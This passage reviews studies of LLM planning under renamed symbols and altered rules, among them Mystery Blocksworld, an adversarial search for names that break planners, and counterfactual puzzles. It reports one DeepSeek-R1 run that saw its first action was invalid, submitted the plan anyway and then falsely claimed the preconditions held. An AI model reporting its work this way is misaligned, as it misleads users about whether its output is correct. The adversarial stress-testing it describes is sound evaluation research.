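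This spread is a reason for caution about every study that tests only one set of replacement words. Depending on the words, a researcher could have reported that QwQ kept about two thirds of its ability or almost none of it. On the "attack" version, QwQ still did better than the other models in the comparison. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model without special reasoning training, fell from 92% to 18% even though it wrote out its steps. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 40% to 2%.

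### Frontier models on 360 new tasks

A test with five blocks is easy, and Mystery Blocksworld is now well known. Corrêa and colleagues used harder tasks, generating 45 new ones in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks. The models received the rules and the task in PDDL, along with two solved examples from other domains, and had one attempt at each task without tools. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, properties and objects.

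| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | none |

Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner and the best classical planner in the comparison, solved 234 tasks within 30 minutes each, and renaming doesn't affect it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three tasks of that total while working with meaningless symbols. In 2023, GPT-4 solved at most 12 of 600 much smaller problems with the same kind of renaming.

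This overturns the old conclusion for the strongest models, because a model whose planning depended on the everyday meanings of names could not have solved 231 of these tasks. Names still matter, since every model that solved any ordinary tasks solved fewer disguised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote considerably more reasoning on the disguised tasks and sometimes hit its 65,536-token limit, which may have caused a few of its failures.

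A model's score on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how much that score falls when names are replaced with random strings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved almost the same number of ordinary tasks, 161 and 157. With random strings, Gemini solved 142 and DeepSeek-R1 only 93, so DeepSeek-R1 depended much more on the names.

### When the model sees through the disguise

Renaming the actions and objects leaves a domain's structure intact, so a model may still recognise it. In Blocksworld, two actions fill the hand and two empty it, and an object can't move while another sits on it. A model has to read the rules to spot this pattern, which GPT-4 seems not to have managed. But a model that does spot it can translate the problem back into blocks and recall the standard procedure instead of deriving a plan from the rules, so its success doesn't show that it reasoned.

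QwQ recognised Blocksworld in one of the 20 disguises, the random strings in the top row of the table. In its written reasoning, it named the task and matched each string to an ordinary action. It used about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, down from the usual 15,000 to 20,000, and scored higher than in any other disguise. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in its training data. They didn't see QwQ recognise Blocksworld under any other names, including meaningless ones such as "flixate" and "grample", so the lack of meaning alone doesn't seem to explain the recognition.

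Corrêa and colleagues could also read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport behind the random strings, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Their results for each domain can show how much this recognition mattered. Each cell gives how many of the 45 tasks were solved with ordinary names and then with random strings.

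| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Identified by Gemini 3.1 Pro* | | | |
| Blocksworld | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor) | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 |
| Transport (deliveries) | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 |
| Total for these four | 104 → 97 | 73 → 43 | 50 → 12 |
| *Never identified* | | | |
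| Childsnack (sandwiches for children) | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 |
| Total for these four | 141 → 134 | 132 → 109 | 107 → 81 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer tasks in each group with random strings than with ordinary names. In the four domains that it never identified, it still solved 134 tasks, compared with 141 under ordinary names. It should have done much worse there if it had succeeded mainly by recognising domains, so recognition can't explain most of its success. The differences within single domains are too small to interpret. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random strings than with ordinary names, presumably by luck, since it had only one attempt at each task.

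Recognition may still have helped Gemini in the four domains it identified. GPT-5 lost 41% of its successes in those domains and 17% in the other four, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. Renaming seems to hurt performance most in the first group, and Gemini might also have lost more there if it hadn't recognised the domains. Familiar names may help more in a famous domain like Blocksworld because they let a model retrieve more stored material. The grid puzzles, Floortile and Sokoban, may also be hard to follow without helpful names for the squares. Corrêa and colleagues report recognition only for Gemini, so these results don't show whether GPT-5 recognised anything.

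A model might also use its familiarity with a domain without naming it. Gemini may have noticed that one disguised task resembled an elevator problem and recalled how to handle such problems, without writing "Miconic". Written reasoning can show that a model recognised a domain, but the lack of any mention doesn't prove that it didn't.

### Blocks as a graph

A problem is harder to recognize when its form changes as well as its names. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) turned Blocksworld into a task about editing a graph, a network of points joined by arrows. The table becomes a root point R, the hand becomes a transfer point T that can hold one thing at a time, and an arrow from A to C means that C is on A. A block is clear if no arrow leaves it. The usual plan for the four-block problem becomes to detach C from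 A, attach C to the root, detach A from the root and attach A to B.

Gemini 3 Pro attempted both versions. In one series of tests, it had to dig blocks out of separate towers and build them into a new one. It found shortest plans for ordinary Blocksworld problems with over 100 goal blocks. It also found shortest plans in the graph version, but began to fail intermittently at around 90 goal blocks and consistently after 150. In another series, the towers became taller and more numerous as the number of goal blocks increased. Gemini solved the smaller problems less reliably in the graph version than in Blocksworld, but the largest problems it solved were in the graph version.

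Bohnet and colleagues conclude that Gemini 3 Pro was reasoning about the structure of the problem rather than remembering how to stack blocks. The result makes it hard to argue that Gemini needed the vocabulary of blocks. But new names such as "detach", "attach", "root" and "leaf" also mean roughly what the rules require, and programmers write a great deal about moving the branches of a tree. Gemini could have drawn on that knowledge instead, which it couldn't have done if the names were random strings.

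Many of Gemini's valid plans were longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues report that it solved about 58% of the ordinary problems in the first series but found a shortest plan for only 21%, so their claim that it follows the optimal length almost perfectly also needs some caution.

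## What a drop after renaming measures

If a model solves fewer problems after the names in them are changed, the original names must have been helping it, since the rules, starting states and goals are the same. The score doesn't show how they helped. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had been matching patterns. That is probably right for GPT-4, but a lower score has at least three other possible explanations.

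A model may derive its plans from the rules but lose track of unfamiliar symbols, as people do with long serial numbers. It may handle meaningless symbols but make mistakes with words that already mean something else. Or it may reason correctly but more slowly, and reach its output limit before it finishes. These explanations lead to different predictions, but more than one can be true of the same model.

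| Explanation | When the drop should be largest | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model had been retrieving | Whenever the familiar names are gone, even on easy problems | A plan that has little to do with the stated rules |
| It loses track of symbols | On long plans, and with names that look alike | A mostly sound plan with a wrong or garbled name in it |
| Misleading words interfere | With real words, especially ones that conflict with the rules | A step that suits the word's everyday meaning |
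| It runs out of room | On problems that need the most writing | An answer that breaks off at the limit |

### Renaming a few words at a time

Debnath and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024 without reasoning training, the same 40 Blocksworld problems at five levels of renaming. At each level, they replaced a larger share of the action and property names with meaningless tokens.

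| Share of names replaced | Valid plans out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 27 (67.5%) |
| 25% | 25 (62.5%) |
| 50% | 19 (47.5%) |
| 75% | 15 (37.5%) |
| All | 16 (40.0%) |

The prompt allowed Qwen to answer that no plan existed, but it attempted one every time, so it didn't lose points by giving up. We can't conclude much about the differences between neighbouring rows from forty problems. The overall fall is more convincing, because the problems were the same throughout.

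Debnath and colleagues attribute the drop to more malformed and inapplicable actions. A malformed action is one that the checking program can't read, and an inapplicable action is one whose preconditions don't hold. Malformed actions suggest that Qwen was losing track of symbols, since a model that retrieved the wrong plan could still have written its steps correctly. Inapplicable actions fit nearly every explanation. Debnath and colleagues don't give separate counts for the two kinds of error, so the errors don't show which explanation is right. Qwen was also limited to 2,048 tokens per answer, and a plan cut off mid-line would have counted as malformed too.

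Qwen solved 16 problems with every name replaced, which is hard to explain if it depended entirely on familiar names. Those problems may have been easy, since half the Blocksworld problems in the pool needed four steps or fewer. Qwen may also have had a hint, because the sample prompt for the group's fully disguised version of Blocksworld still contains the comment "Blocks planning domain".

In another test by the same group, the drop disappeared. Qwen solved 12 of 40 ordinary problems and 14 of 40 disguised ones, but this time the two sets contained different problems. Its score with ordinary names had fallen from 67.5% in the first experiment to 30% in this one, a bigger change than complete renaming caused in the first. Comparing separately generated sets of problems can therefore easily hide the effect of renaming or produce a false one.

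### Words, strings and placeholders

An experimenter can separate interference from the loss of familiar names by comparing several kinds of new name. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, did this with 35 games written in a formal language. The models received a game's rules and five rounds of moves, and had to write out the exact resulting state. The task requires applying rules and tracking symbols, but it involves no planning, so a model can't succeed by retrieving a plan.

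| Names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Numbered placeholders ("term1", "term2") | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Unrelated nouns ("chair", "forest") | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

All four models did worst with unrelated nouns, as the interference explanation predicts. Numbered placeholders have no misleading meaning but look very similar to one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama did worse with them than with random strings, which suggests these models had some trouble telling symbols apart, but the other two models did about equally well with both.

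The drop also grew with the number of moves. Replacing the original names with placeholders lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 9 points after one move and by 18 points after ten. A model that loses track of symbols should show this pattern, but any small error that can occur at each step would also produce it.

In Blocksworld, o1-preview had done worse with random strings than with misleading words, which is the opposite order. Those strings were 16 characters long, whereas Świechowski and colleagues used strings of five to eight. Longer strings may be harder to keep apart, so the difficulty of random strings probably depends on their length.

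*INDUCTION* (2026), which tests whether models can find logical formulas that fit given examples, includes a small pilot that comes close to isolating the effect of new names. The pilot replaced symbols that were already meaningless letters, such as P and Q, with nonsense words such as "Foo" and "Blorp". On 30 problems, GPT-5.2 went from 20 correct answers to 22, and Gemini 3 went from 12 to 10. Renaming seems to have little effect on these models' accuracy when the old names had no useful meaning, though a test of 30 problems could easily miss a modest effect.

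A model's drop after renaming can be compared with people's. Kambhampati's five volunteers succeeded on disguised Blocksworld, but nobody tested them with ordinary names, so their success doesn't show how much the disguise affected them. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reused an earlier study of 50 computer science undergraduates who predicted the output of short programs. The students were right 40% of the time with the original names, 39% with meaningless ones and 38% with misleading ones.

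Le and colleagues tested small models on the same programs. The best, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 64% with both original and meaningless names but 52% with misleading ones. For this model, at least on this task, misleading names were much worse than meaningless ones. Neither change had much effect on the students' scores. But predicting what a program prints is a different task from planning, and the students, who were wrong 60% of the time to begin with, may have been struggling with more than the names.

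### Searching for the names that hurt most

Tests with random names measure how well a model handles a typical renaming. To get closer to the worst case, Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, ran an automated search that favoured names under which a reasoning model's plans failed. A solver confirmed that the renamed problems still had solutions.

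Obadinma and Zhu mainly tested DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025. They used Blocksworld with up to five blocks and two tasks in a small grid world. In Unlock, an agent fetches a key and opens a door, and in Go To Object, it walks up to a particular object. Each percentage is based on 250 problems, each attempted once.

| Model and task | Ordinary names | Random English words | Names found by the search |
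|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Unlock | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Go To Object | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| o4-mini, Unlock | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| o4-mini, Go To Object | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| o4-mini, Blocksworld | 92% | 44% | 40% |

Obadinma and Zhu report drops of over 70%, and o4-mini lost 77 points in Unlock, but the losses elsewhere were smaller. In Blocksworld, renaming with random words had already lowered o4-mini's score by 48 points, and the search lowered it by only four more.

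In Go To Object, a task that involves little more than walking across a four-by-four grid, DeepSeek-R1 lost three points with random words and 68 with the searched names. R1 could usually plan without the familiar names, but some unfamiliar names made it perform much worse. Testing only random words would have suggested that R1 hardly needed familiar names, while testing only the searched names might have suggested that it couldn't plan.

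Two of the other setups test whether the models were losing track of the state. In one, the model chose one action at a time and received an update after each. The Blocksworld updates listed every fact that was now true, so the model didn't have to remember the state. R1's success still fell from 64% with ordinary names to 24% with random words and 16% with the searched names. Forgetting which blocks are clear can't explain the drop, although R1 could still have confused one symbol with another. In Go To Object, where the updates gave the agent's position, R1 still solved 92% of its problems with the searched names.

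The other setup allowed up to three attempts and told the model when a plan had failed. R1 then solved 76% of the Blocksworld problems with the searched names, up from 33%. If each attempt had an independent 33% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 70% of the time, so retrying alone could account for nearly all of the gain. This suggests that R1 could solve most of these problems, but not reliably. Extra attempts hardly helped o4-mini, which went from 40% to 44%.

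### Can a model understand a domain it can't plan in?

Obadinma and Zhu also asked the models to work out what the strange names meant and suggest sensible replacements. They then rewrote the problems using each model's suggested names and had the same model plan again. In Go To Object, another language model judged that 82% of o4-mini's suggestions matched the original meanings, and o4-mini's success rate rose from 60% to 98%. Obadinma and Zhu conclude that there is a gap between understanding a domain and planning in it.

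That result is striking, especially since GPT-4 made little use of a complete dictionary for Mystery Blocksworld. But the Blocksworld figures are less impressive. The judge accepted 53% of R1's suggestions and 49% of o4-mini's, and some of these matches were almost automatic. Five of the 14 names are letters that name blocks, and under the judge's instructions any common object or generic label counted as a match for them.

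R1's success in Blocksworld rose from 33% to 55% with its own suggested names, but it had solved 56% with random English words. The suggestions may have helped R1 mainly by replacing awkward names with manageable ones, rather than by restoring the right meanings. o4-mini solved 64% with the suggested names and 44% with random words, so recovering some of the meaning probably helped it.

*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) gives stronger evidence of a gap. It compares asking a model for a plan with asking it to translate the description into PDDL, which a classical planner then solves. On 100 Mystery Blocksworld problems, GPT-4o wrote no valid plans, but its translations led to 70 correct ones. Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller open model, also wrote no valid plans, but its translations led to 98. So these models could reproduce the rules accurately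 despite the misleading words, and misreading alone doesn't explain their failure to plan. However, the descriptions listed every precondition and effect almost exactly as PDDL does, so a model could translate them without understanding what follows from the rules.

Huang and Zhang also varied the wording of ordinary Blocksworld. Their most formal version spelled out each action's preconditions and effects. The most natural one described the game roughly as a person might, and left out details that a reader would take for granted, such as that a block on top of a stack is clear. These are the numbers of valid plans out of 100 when the models planned directly:

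| Model | Natural wording | In between | Every rule spelled out | Every rule spelled out, Mystery names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33 | 35 | 29 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 85 | 86 | 21 |
| o3-mini | 87 | 87 | 96 | 74 |

The Mystery problems were a different set, so the last column allows only a rough comparison. Even so, R1 planned just as well when the description left many of the rules unstated, and far worse when it stated every rule under misleading names. In ordinary Blocksworld, then, R1 must have drawn much of what it needed from world knowledge. It might still have reasoned out the order of the steps, but from rules it remembered rather than the rules in the prompt. Spelling out the rules did seem to help o3-mini, and its performance dropped much less under the Mystery names.

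Natural wording caused more trouble when the models had to write the rules in PDDL than when they planned directly. GPT-4o's translations led to 89 correct plans when every rule was spelled out and 60 with natural wording, while o3-mini's fell from 94 to 68. A model that plans directly can rely on the fact that a block is clear without mentioning it, but a PDDL translation that leaves the fact out may be unsolvable.

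### More writing in place of familiar names

Reasoning models often write more when the names are unfamiliar, as Corrêa and colleagues found with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Obadinma and Zhu's Blocksworld tests, R1's average output grew from about 14,000 tokens with ordinary names to 26,000 with random words and 31,000 with the searched names.

The extra writing seems to help somewhat. R1 wrote an average of 34,000 tokens under the searched names it handled well and 31,000 under those it usually failed with. For random words, the averages were 28,000 and 23,000. Plausibly, R1 had to work out in writing what each action did, which it could have recognized at once from familiar names. If R1 could only retrieve plans by their familiar names, its successes probably wouldn't involve so much more text. However, the maze experiments by Kambhampati's group showed that length doesn't prove reasoning.

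These figures also count against the idea that R1 failed because it ran out of space for its answer, since its failures weren't the longest answers. In Go To Object, R1 wrote less under the searched names than under the ordinary ones. It seems to have stopped checking its work under the searched names where it failed, since it used words that often mark a correction, such as "wait" and "but", only about four times per answer, compared with 34 times under the searched names it handled well.

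In one failed Blocksworld attempt, for example, R1 found that its first action wasn't allowed and wrote that the objects might be "not what I think". It eventually submitted the plan anyway, citing the complexity and the time. In its final answer, it then claimed that the starting facts satisfied that action's preconditions.

The length limit on responses could still explain other results, including some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures and Qwen 2.5-72B's malformed actions. Experimenters could easily check this by reporting how many failures ended at the limit, or by raising the limit and rerunning those problems.

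### What large and small drops show

Renaming changes only the names, so a drop on the same problems is good evidence that a model's success depended on them, whichever of the four explanations is correct. Showing that the model wasn't reasoning is much harder. Its score should fall to about the level of guessing, even on short problems, under several sets of distinct and meaningless names, and with plenty of room to write. GPT-4 comes fairly close, since it failed almost every small problem with random strings. Qwen 2.5-72B still solved 40% of its problems with every name replaced, so it doesn't fit.

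A search for harmful names needs particular care, because it measures something different from an ordinary renaming test. Let s₀ be a model's score with ordinary names and s(r) its score under a renaming r. The drop is

d(r) = s₀ − s(r).

Trying random names estimates the average of d(r), while a search tries to maximize it. A classical planner has d(r) = 0 for every renaming, so the worst case matters to anyone who wants to replace one with a language model. But a solver can reason and still have a large worst-case drop. People also reason less well about unfamiliar material, and nobody has searched for the names that would confuse them most.

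A small drop is stronger evidence than a large one because fewer things can cause it. Suppose a model is equally likely to reason from the rules or to depend on familiar names. If it depends on the names, it will show a large drop, say, 95% of the time. If it reasons, it might still show one half the time, because it loses track, is confused by misleading words or runs out of space. A large drop then lowers the probability that the model reasons from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%. A small drop raises it to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. These numbers are invented, but a small drop remains the stronger evidence as long as models that reason often show large drops and models that depend on names rarely show small ones.

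For a small drop to suggest reasoning, the model must also have done well with the ordinary names. Mistral-7B had no drop only because it solved none of the problems that Debnath and colleagues gave it, with either ordinary or disguised names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's small drop is far more impressive because the model started with a high score on hard tasks.

Even then, a small drop can't rule out that the model recognised the domain behind the new names and used a procedure it remembered.

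## Changing the rules while keeping the names

A remembered procedure still works when only the names change. A changed-rule test keeps the familiar names, which leaves the problem easy to read, but changes the rules so that the usual plan fails. A model that plans from world knowledge should then give a different answer from one that plans from the stated rules.

Failures are also easier to interpret after a rule change than after renaming. A bad plan after renaming might mean the model was retrieving, or just that it mixed up two strings. After a rule change, an experimenter can check the failed plan with a validator under the original rules. If it passes, the model has probably given the plan for the familiar version of the problem.

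### Four blocks and no putting down

Take the problem in which C is on A, and A, B and D are on the table. The goal is to have A on B. Now suppose the rules forbid putting any block on the table. The usual plan breaks at its second step, "put down C". The hand has to leave C on another block, and D is the only one that works:

1. unstack C from A
2. stack C on D
3. pick up A
4. stack A on B

If the experimenter also removes D, no plan exists. The hand can't lift A until it has moved C, and C can go only on B. A can then go only on C, and after that the hand can only lift A and put it back. Moving B first doesn't help, because B would have to go on C and would stay there.

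| Answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Puts C on the table | The model followed the usual plan or missed the new rule |
| Puts C on B, then tries to stack A on B | It obeyed the new rule but didn't look ahead |
| Puts C on D | It used the new rule |
| Says that no plan exists, with D present | It gave up too early |
| Says that no plan exists, with D removed | It ruled out every plan, or it calls any odd problem impossible |

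The two versions work best as a pair, because a model that answers "impossible" to every odd problem gets the version without D right but fails the other. Many earlier models tended to make the opposite error, giving plans for tasks that had no solution. Testing the model on the problem under the ordinary rules also helps, because those rules allow putting C on D too, and a model might make that move by chance.

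Only some rule changes work for this purpose. If the hand could pull A out from under C and let C drop to the table, two steps would be enough, but the usual four would still reach the goal. A validator would therefore accept the four-step plan from a model that had ignored the change.

### GPT-4 in base nine

In 2023, Wu and colleagues ran this kind of test on GPT-4 and three other models. They treated a task as a function of an input and a set of assumed conditions, kept the task the same, changed the conditions and compared the models' accuracy.

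A model might do worse simply because it never took in the change. To test for this, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, a much simpler question whose answer depends on the altered condition. For base nine, they asked which number comes next after a given one. (After 18 comes 20.) These are GPT-4's results on four of their 11 tasks, with a prompt to think step by step:

| Task and change | Default | Altered | Check passed |
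|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers, in base 9 instead of 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows, from premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Working out what a program does, when lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Giving the coordinates of three objects, with the compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |

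Misunderstanding the new rules explains little of the drop in scores. If GPT-4 had misread base nine in 10% of the additions and otherwise done as well as in base ten, it would have scored about 88%. When the compass was turned around, it could state the new directions every time but placed all three objects correctly in nine of 100 problems. The smaller drop on the logic problems is consistent with the bias towards believable conclusions that other researchers have found in models and people.

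GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, but only 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. Familiarity explains this pattern better than difficulty does, because programmers use base 16 all the time, while its six extra digits should make it harder than base 9.

But GPT-4 did more than recite. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, it scored 88.4% in base 9, against 99.9% in base 10. These results support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

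### Reasoning models and altered puzzles

A reasoning model has more opportunity to notice a changed rule and work out what follows. *CTE-Bench* (2026) includes a small test of whether this helps. It delayed some effects in simulated software services and had models predict what would happen. On the 37 steps that tested these effects, DeepSeek V4-Flash was right 54% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 78% with it on. The comparison is preliminary, but both results come from the same model, so differences between models can't explain the gap.

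*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on well-known riddles and logic puzzles, and on versions edited to be as trivial as possible. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the edited versions, often because they gave the original solution. Difficulty can't explain the drop, since the edits made the puzzles easier. Prompts that encouraged structured thinking helped but didn't close the gap.

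How often models fail such puzzles depends heavily on how people choose them. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), people made minimal edits to famous puzzles so that the answer became obvious. They were instructed to check that large models still gave the old solution, and to start again if the models didn't. Puzzles collected this way prove that the error exists, but the failure rate on them is weak evidence of how common it is.

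One example in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) shows how the error can happen. In the original puzzle, which gives the Fibonacci numbers, a pair of rabbits breeds and the population grows each month. In the edited version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model without reasoning training got this right. A reasoning model generated the literal reading but rejected it as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and gave the Fibonacci answer.

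That model had read the condition, so a comprehension check might not have caught the problem. It used the extra writing to justify returning to the familiar puzzle. A person might also suspect a misprint in a puzzle about infertile rabbits, but a planning prompt that lists an action's preconditions gives less reason to suspect one.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave contrary-to-fact rules to two small models trained by reinforcement learning, the method behind most reasoning models. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion. The paper concludes that such models "consistently default to reciting memorized knowledge", but this is too strong, since the larger model still got about two fifths of the answers right.

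### One more sentence in Blocksworld

Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, brought the idea to planning. Their benchmark, CoPE, adds a one-sentence constraint to each of 100 Blocksworld problems with up to 15 blocks. They also ran a version with meaningless placeholders for all the names. These are the percentages of correct plans when the models planned directly:

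| Model | Ordinary names | With constraint | Placeholders | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 | 59 | 88 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92 | 48 | 33 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 54 | 24 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, not thinking | 47 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Adding a one-sentence constraint lowered Gemini's score by 39 points with the familiar names and by 63 points with placeholders. If Gemini had failed because familiar words led it to the usual plan, the drop should have been smaller with placeholders, so it is doubtful that the 39-point drop is strong evidence of retrieval. Gemini may have recognised Blocksworld despite the placeholders, but something other than the familiar names probably contributed to its failures. The other models scored too low with placeholders for a useful comparison.

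The constraints are one possible cause. CoPE's example starts with a red block on a blue one and a yellow block beside them, and the goal is to swap red and blue. That normally takes four steps. One constraint puts all three blocks on the table at the start, which contradicts the description and cuts the plan to two steps. Another requires moving yellow immediately after red, which raises the number of steps to six. A third limits every stack to one block, so no plan exists, although the prompt's instruction is to give the plan that would solve the problem. The average score therefore mixes easier, harder and impossible problems, and in some of them the constraint changes the start or the goal rather than a rule.

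Huang and colleagues also had the models write the problem in PDDL for a classical planner to solve. This is a demanding test of comprehension, because the model has to express the constraint but doesn't have to plan around it. When Gemini first wrote the PDDL without the constraint and then edited it, 74% of the resulting plans were correct, compared with 59% when it planned directly. It seems to have understood some constraints that it couldn't plan with. DeepSeek-R1 did worse through PDDL (42%) than when it planned directly (54%). Gemini's 74% is still well below the 97% it reached without constraints, so some of its errors came from expressing the constraint rather than searching for a plan.

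### Constraints that lengthen the plan

*LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used a program to add constraints to problems in five domains. In Blocksworld, some constraints forbid putting particular blocks on the table, much as in the four-block example. The models had to find a shortest plan. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, did so in 76% of Blocksworld runs with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. Each figure comes from 30 runs, so the gap between three and five constraints is about one run.

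We can't infer much about retrieval from this steep fall, because the program is designed to pick constraints that make the shortest plan longer. In one grid-world problem, an agent could reach a red ball in four actions, but it needed 14 under three constraints, one of which kept a green door locked.

Three failed plans for that problem show why the type of error matters. o3's plan included picking up a box that it wasn't facing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's included dropping something in front of a door, where there was no free space. Both plans failed to account for the situation or an ordinary precondition. Only DeepSeek-R1's plan contained the error expected from a model that falls back on the usual plan. It left out one of the added constraints, which required moving a purple box into another room.

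### When lava is safe

The constraints in CoPE and LexiCon mostly restrict what a plan may do. Reversing what a familiar thing does challenges world knowledge more directly. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does this with *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the rules are words on the board, such as "wall is stop", that the player can push around to make new rules. The paper compares 45 levels whose rules fit common sense with 45 whose rules contradict it, for example by making lava safe.

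| Player | Familiar rules | Contrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, choosing moves | 62.2% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program to play | 71.1% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing moves | 57.8% | 13.3% |
| People, after a tutorial video | 95.6% | 82.2% |

People scored 13 points lower on the contrary levels than on the familiar ones, which gives a rough idea of how much harder the contrary levels are, though some of that drop probably came from people's own expectations about lava and walls. Gemini's score fell by 49 points. This is some of the best evidence that familiar meanings can mislead a strong recent model when it plans. It isn't conclusive, because Gemini already failed more than a third of the familiar levels, and a slightly harder level may hurt a weak player more than a strong one.

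Xu and colleagues also measured the pull of familiar meanings directly in smaller open models. In 45 scenarios, they compared the probability of the next move that fits the stated rules with that of the move that fits common sense:

ΔP = P(move from the rules) − P(move from common sense).

A negative value means the model leans towards common sense. Llama-3-70B scored −0.18 when the prompt gave the rules in English and +0.29 when it gave the same rules as program code. Llama-3-70B also leaned further towards common sense than the 8-billion-parameter version, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that scale can make the problem worse. Their game results don't show this, since Qwen2.5-72B won three of the 45 contrary levels and the 7-billion-parameter version won one.

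Training can reduce the pull of common sense. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on about 600 pairs of examples. Each pair showed the same board under contradictory rules, so the model had to use the rules to find the right answer. The model wrote the rules as code, and a search program chose the moves. This system won 93.3% of the familiar levels and 75.6% of the levels that contradicted common sense. Standard fine-tuning gave 88.9% and 60.0%, so the paired examples helped most where common sense was wrong.

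### A free hand for the toothpaste

Household tasks offer milder examples. A person can usually open a tube of toothpaste while holding a toothbrush. *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (Borro, Riddle and colleagues, 2025) uses a domain based on VirtualHome in which the agent needs a free hand to open the tube. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose each action in turn from a list of those currently possible. It usually picked up both the brush and the tube, and completed the toothbrushing task in only 10% to 12% of runs.

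When the prompt mentioned the free hand, success rose to between 28% and 66%, depending on the kind of draft plan the model had. When the tube was already open, success rose to at least 90%. GPT-4o-mini could evidently plan toothbrushing, but it often couldn't work around the unusual precondition even when the prompt stated it.

The hint makes this a fair test. In another task, the model had to throw away an apple, and it usually opened the bin and dropped the apple. In this domain, "drop" only empties the hand, and a separate action puts things into containers. The model succeeded 2% of the time, but it hadn't ignored any stated rule. The prompt didn't define "drop", so it was reasonable to assume the everyday meaning.

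Borro and colleagues also changed the starting state, leaving the television on and the fridge, microwave and bin open. When GPT-4o-mini wrote a whole plan in advance from a prompt that listed the state of every object, its average success on four tasks fell from 36% to 13%, and it failed three of the four tasks every time. With a prompt that didn't describe the home, success fell from 48% to zero, but that drop means little because the model wasn't told the starting state. Choosing actions one by one with the help of a plan written in advance worked about equally well in both homes, at 75% and 77%, presumably because the list of possible actions no longer included steps like opening an open fridge.

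### Is the altered problem just harder?

A model that reasons well but not perfectly will also do worse if the new rules make a problem harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule this out, and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. For example, base 11 has an extra digit to learn, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average.

Planning has an advantage here, because a classical planner can measure several kinds of difficulty. An experimenter can compute the length L of the shortest plan for each altered problem and the number N of states that a fixed search method examines before finding it. The next step is to pick a problem with ordinary rules and about the same L and N. The effect of the rule change is then

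P(valid plan | ordinary rules, L, N) − P(valid plan | altered rules, L, N).
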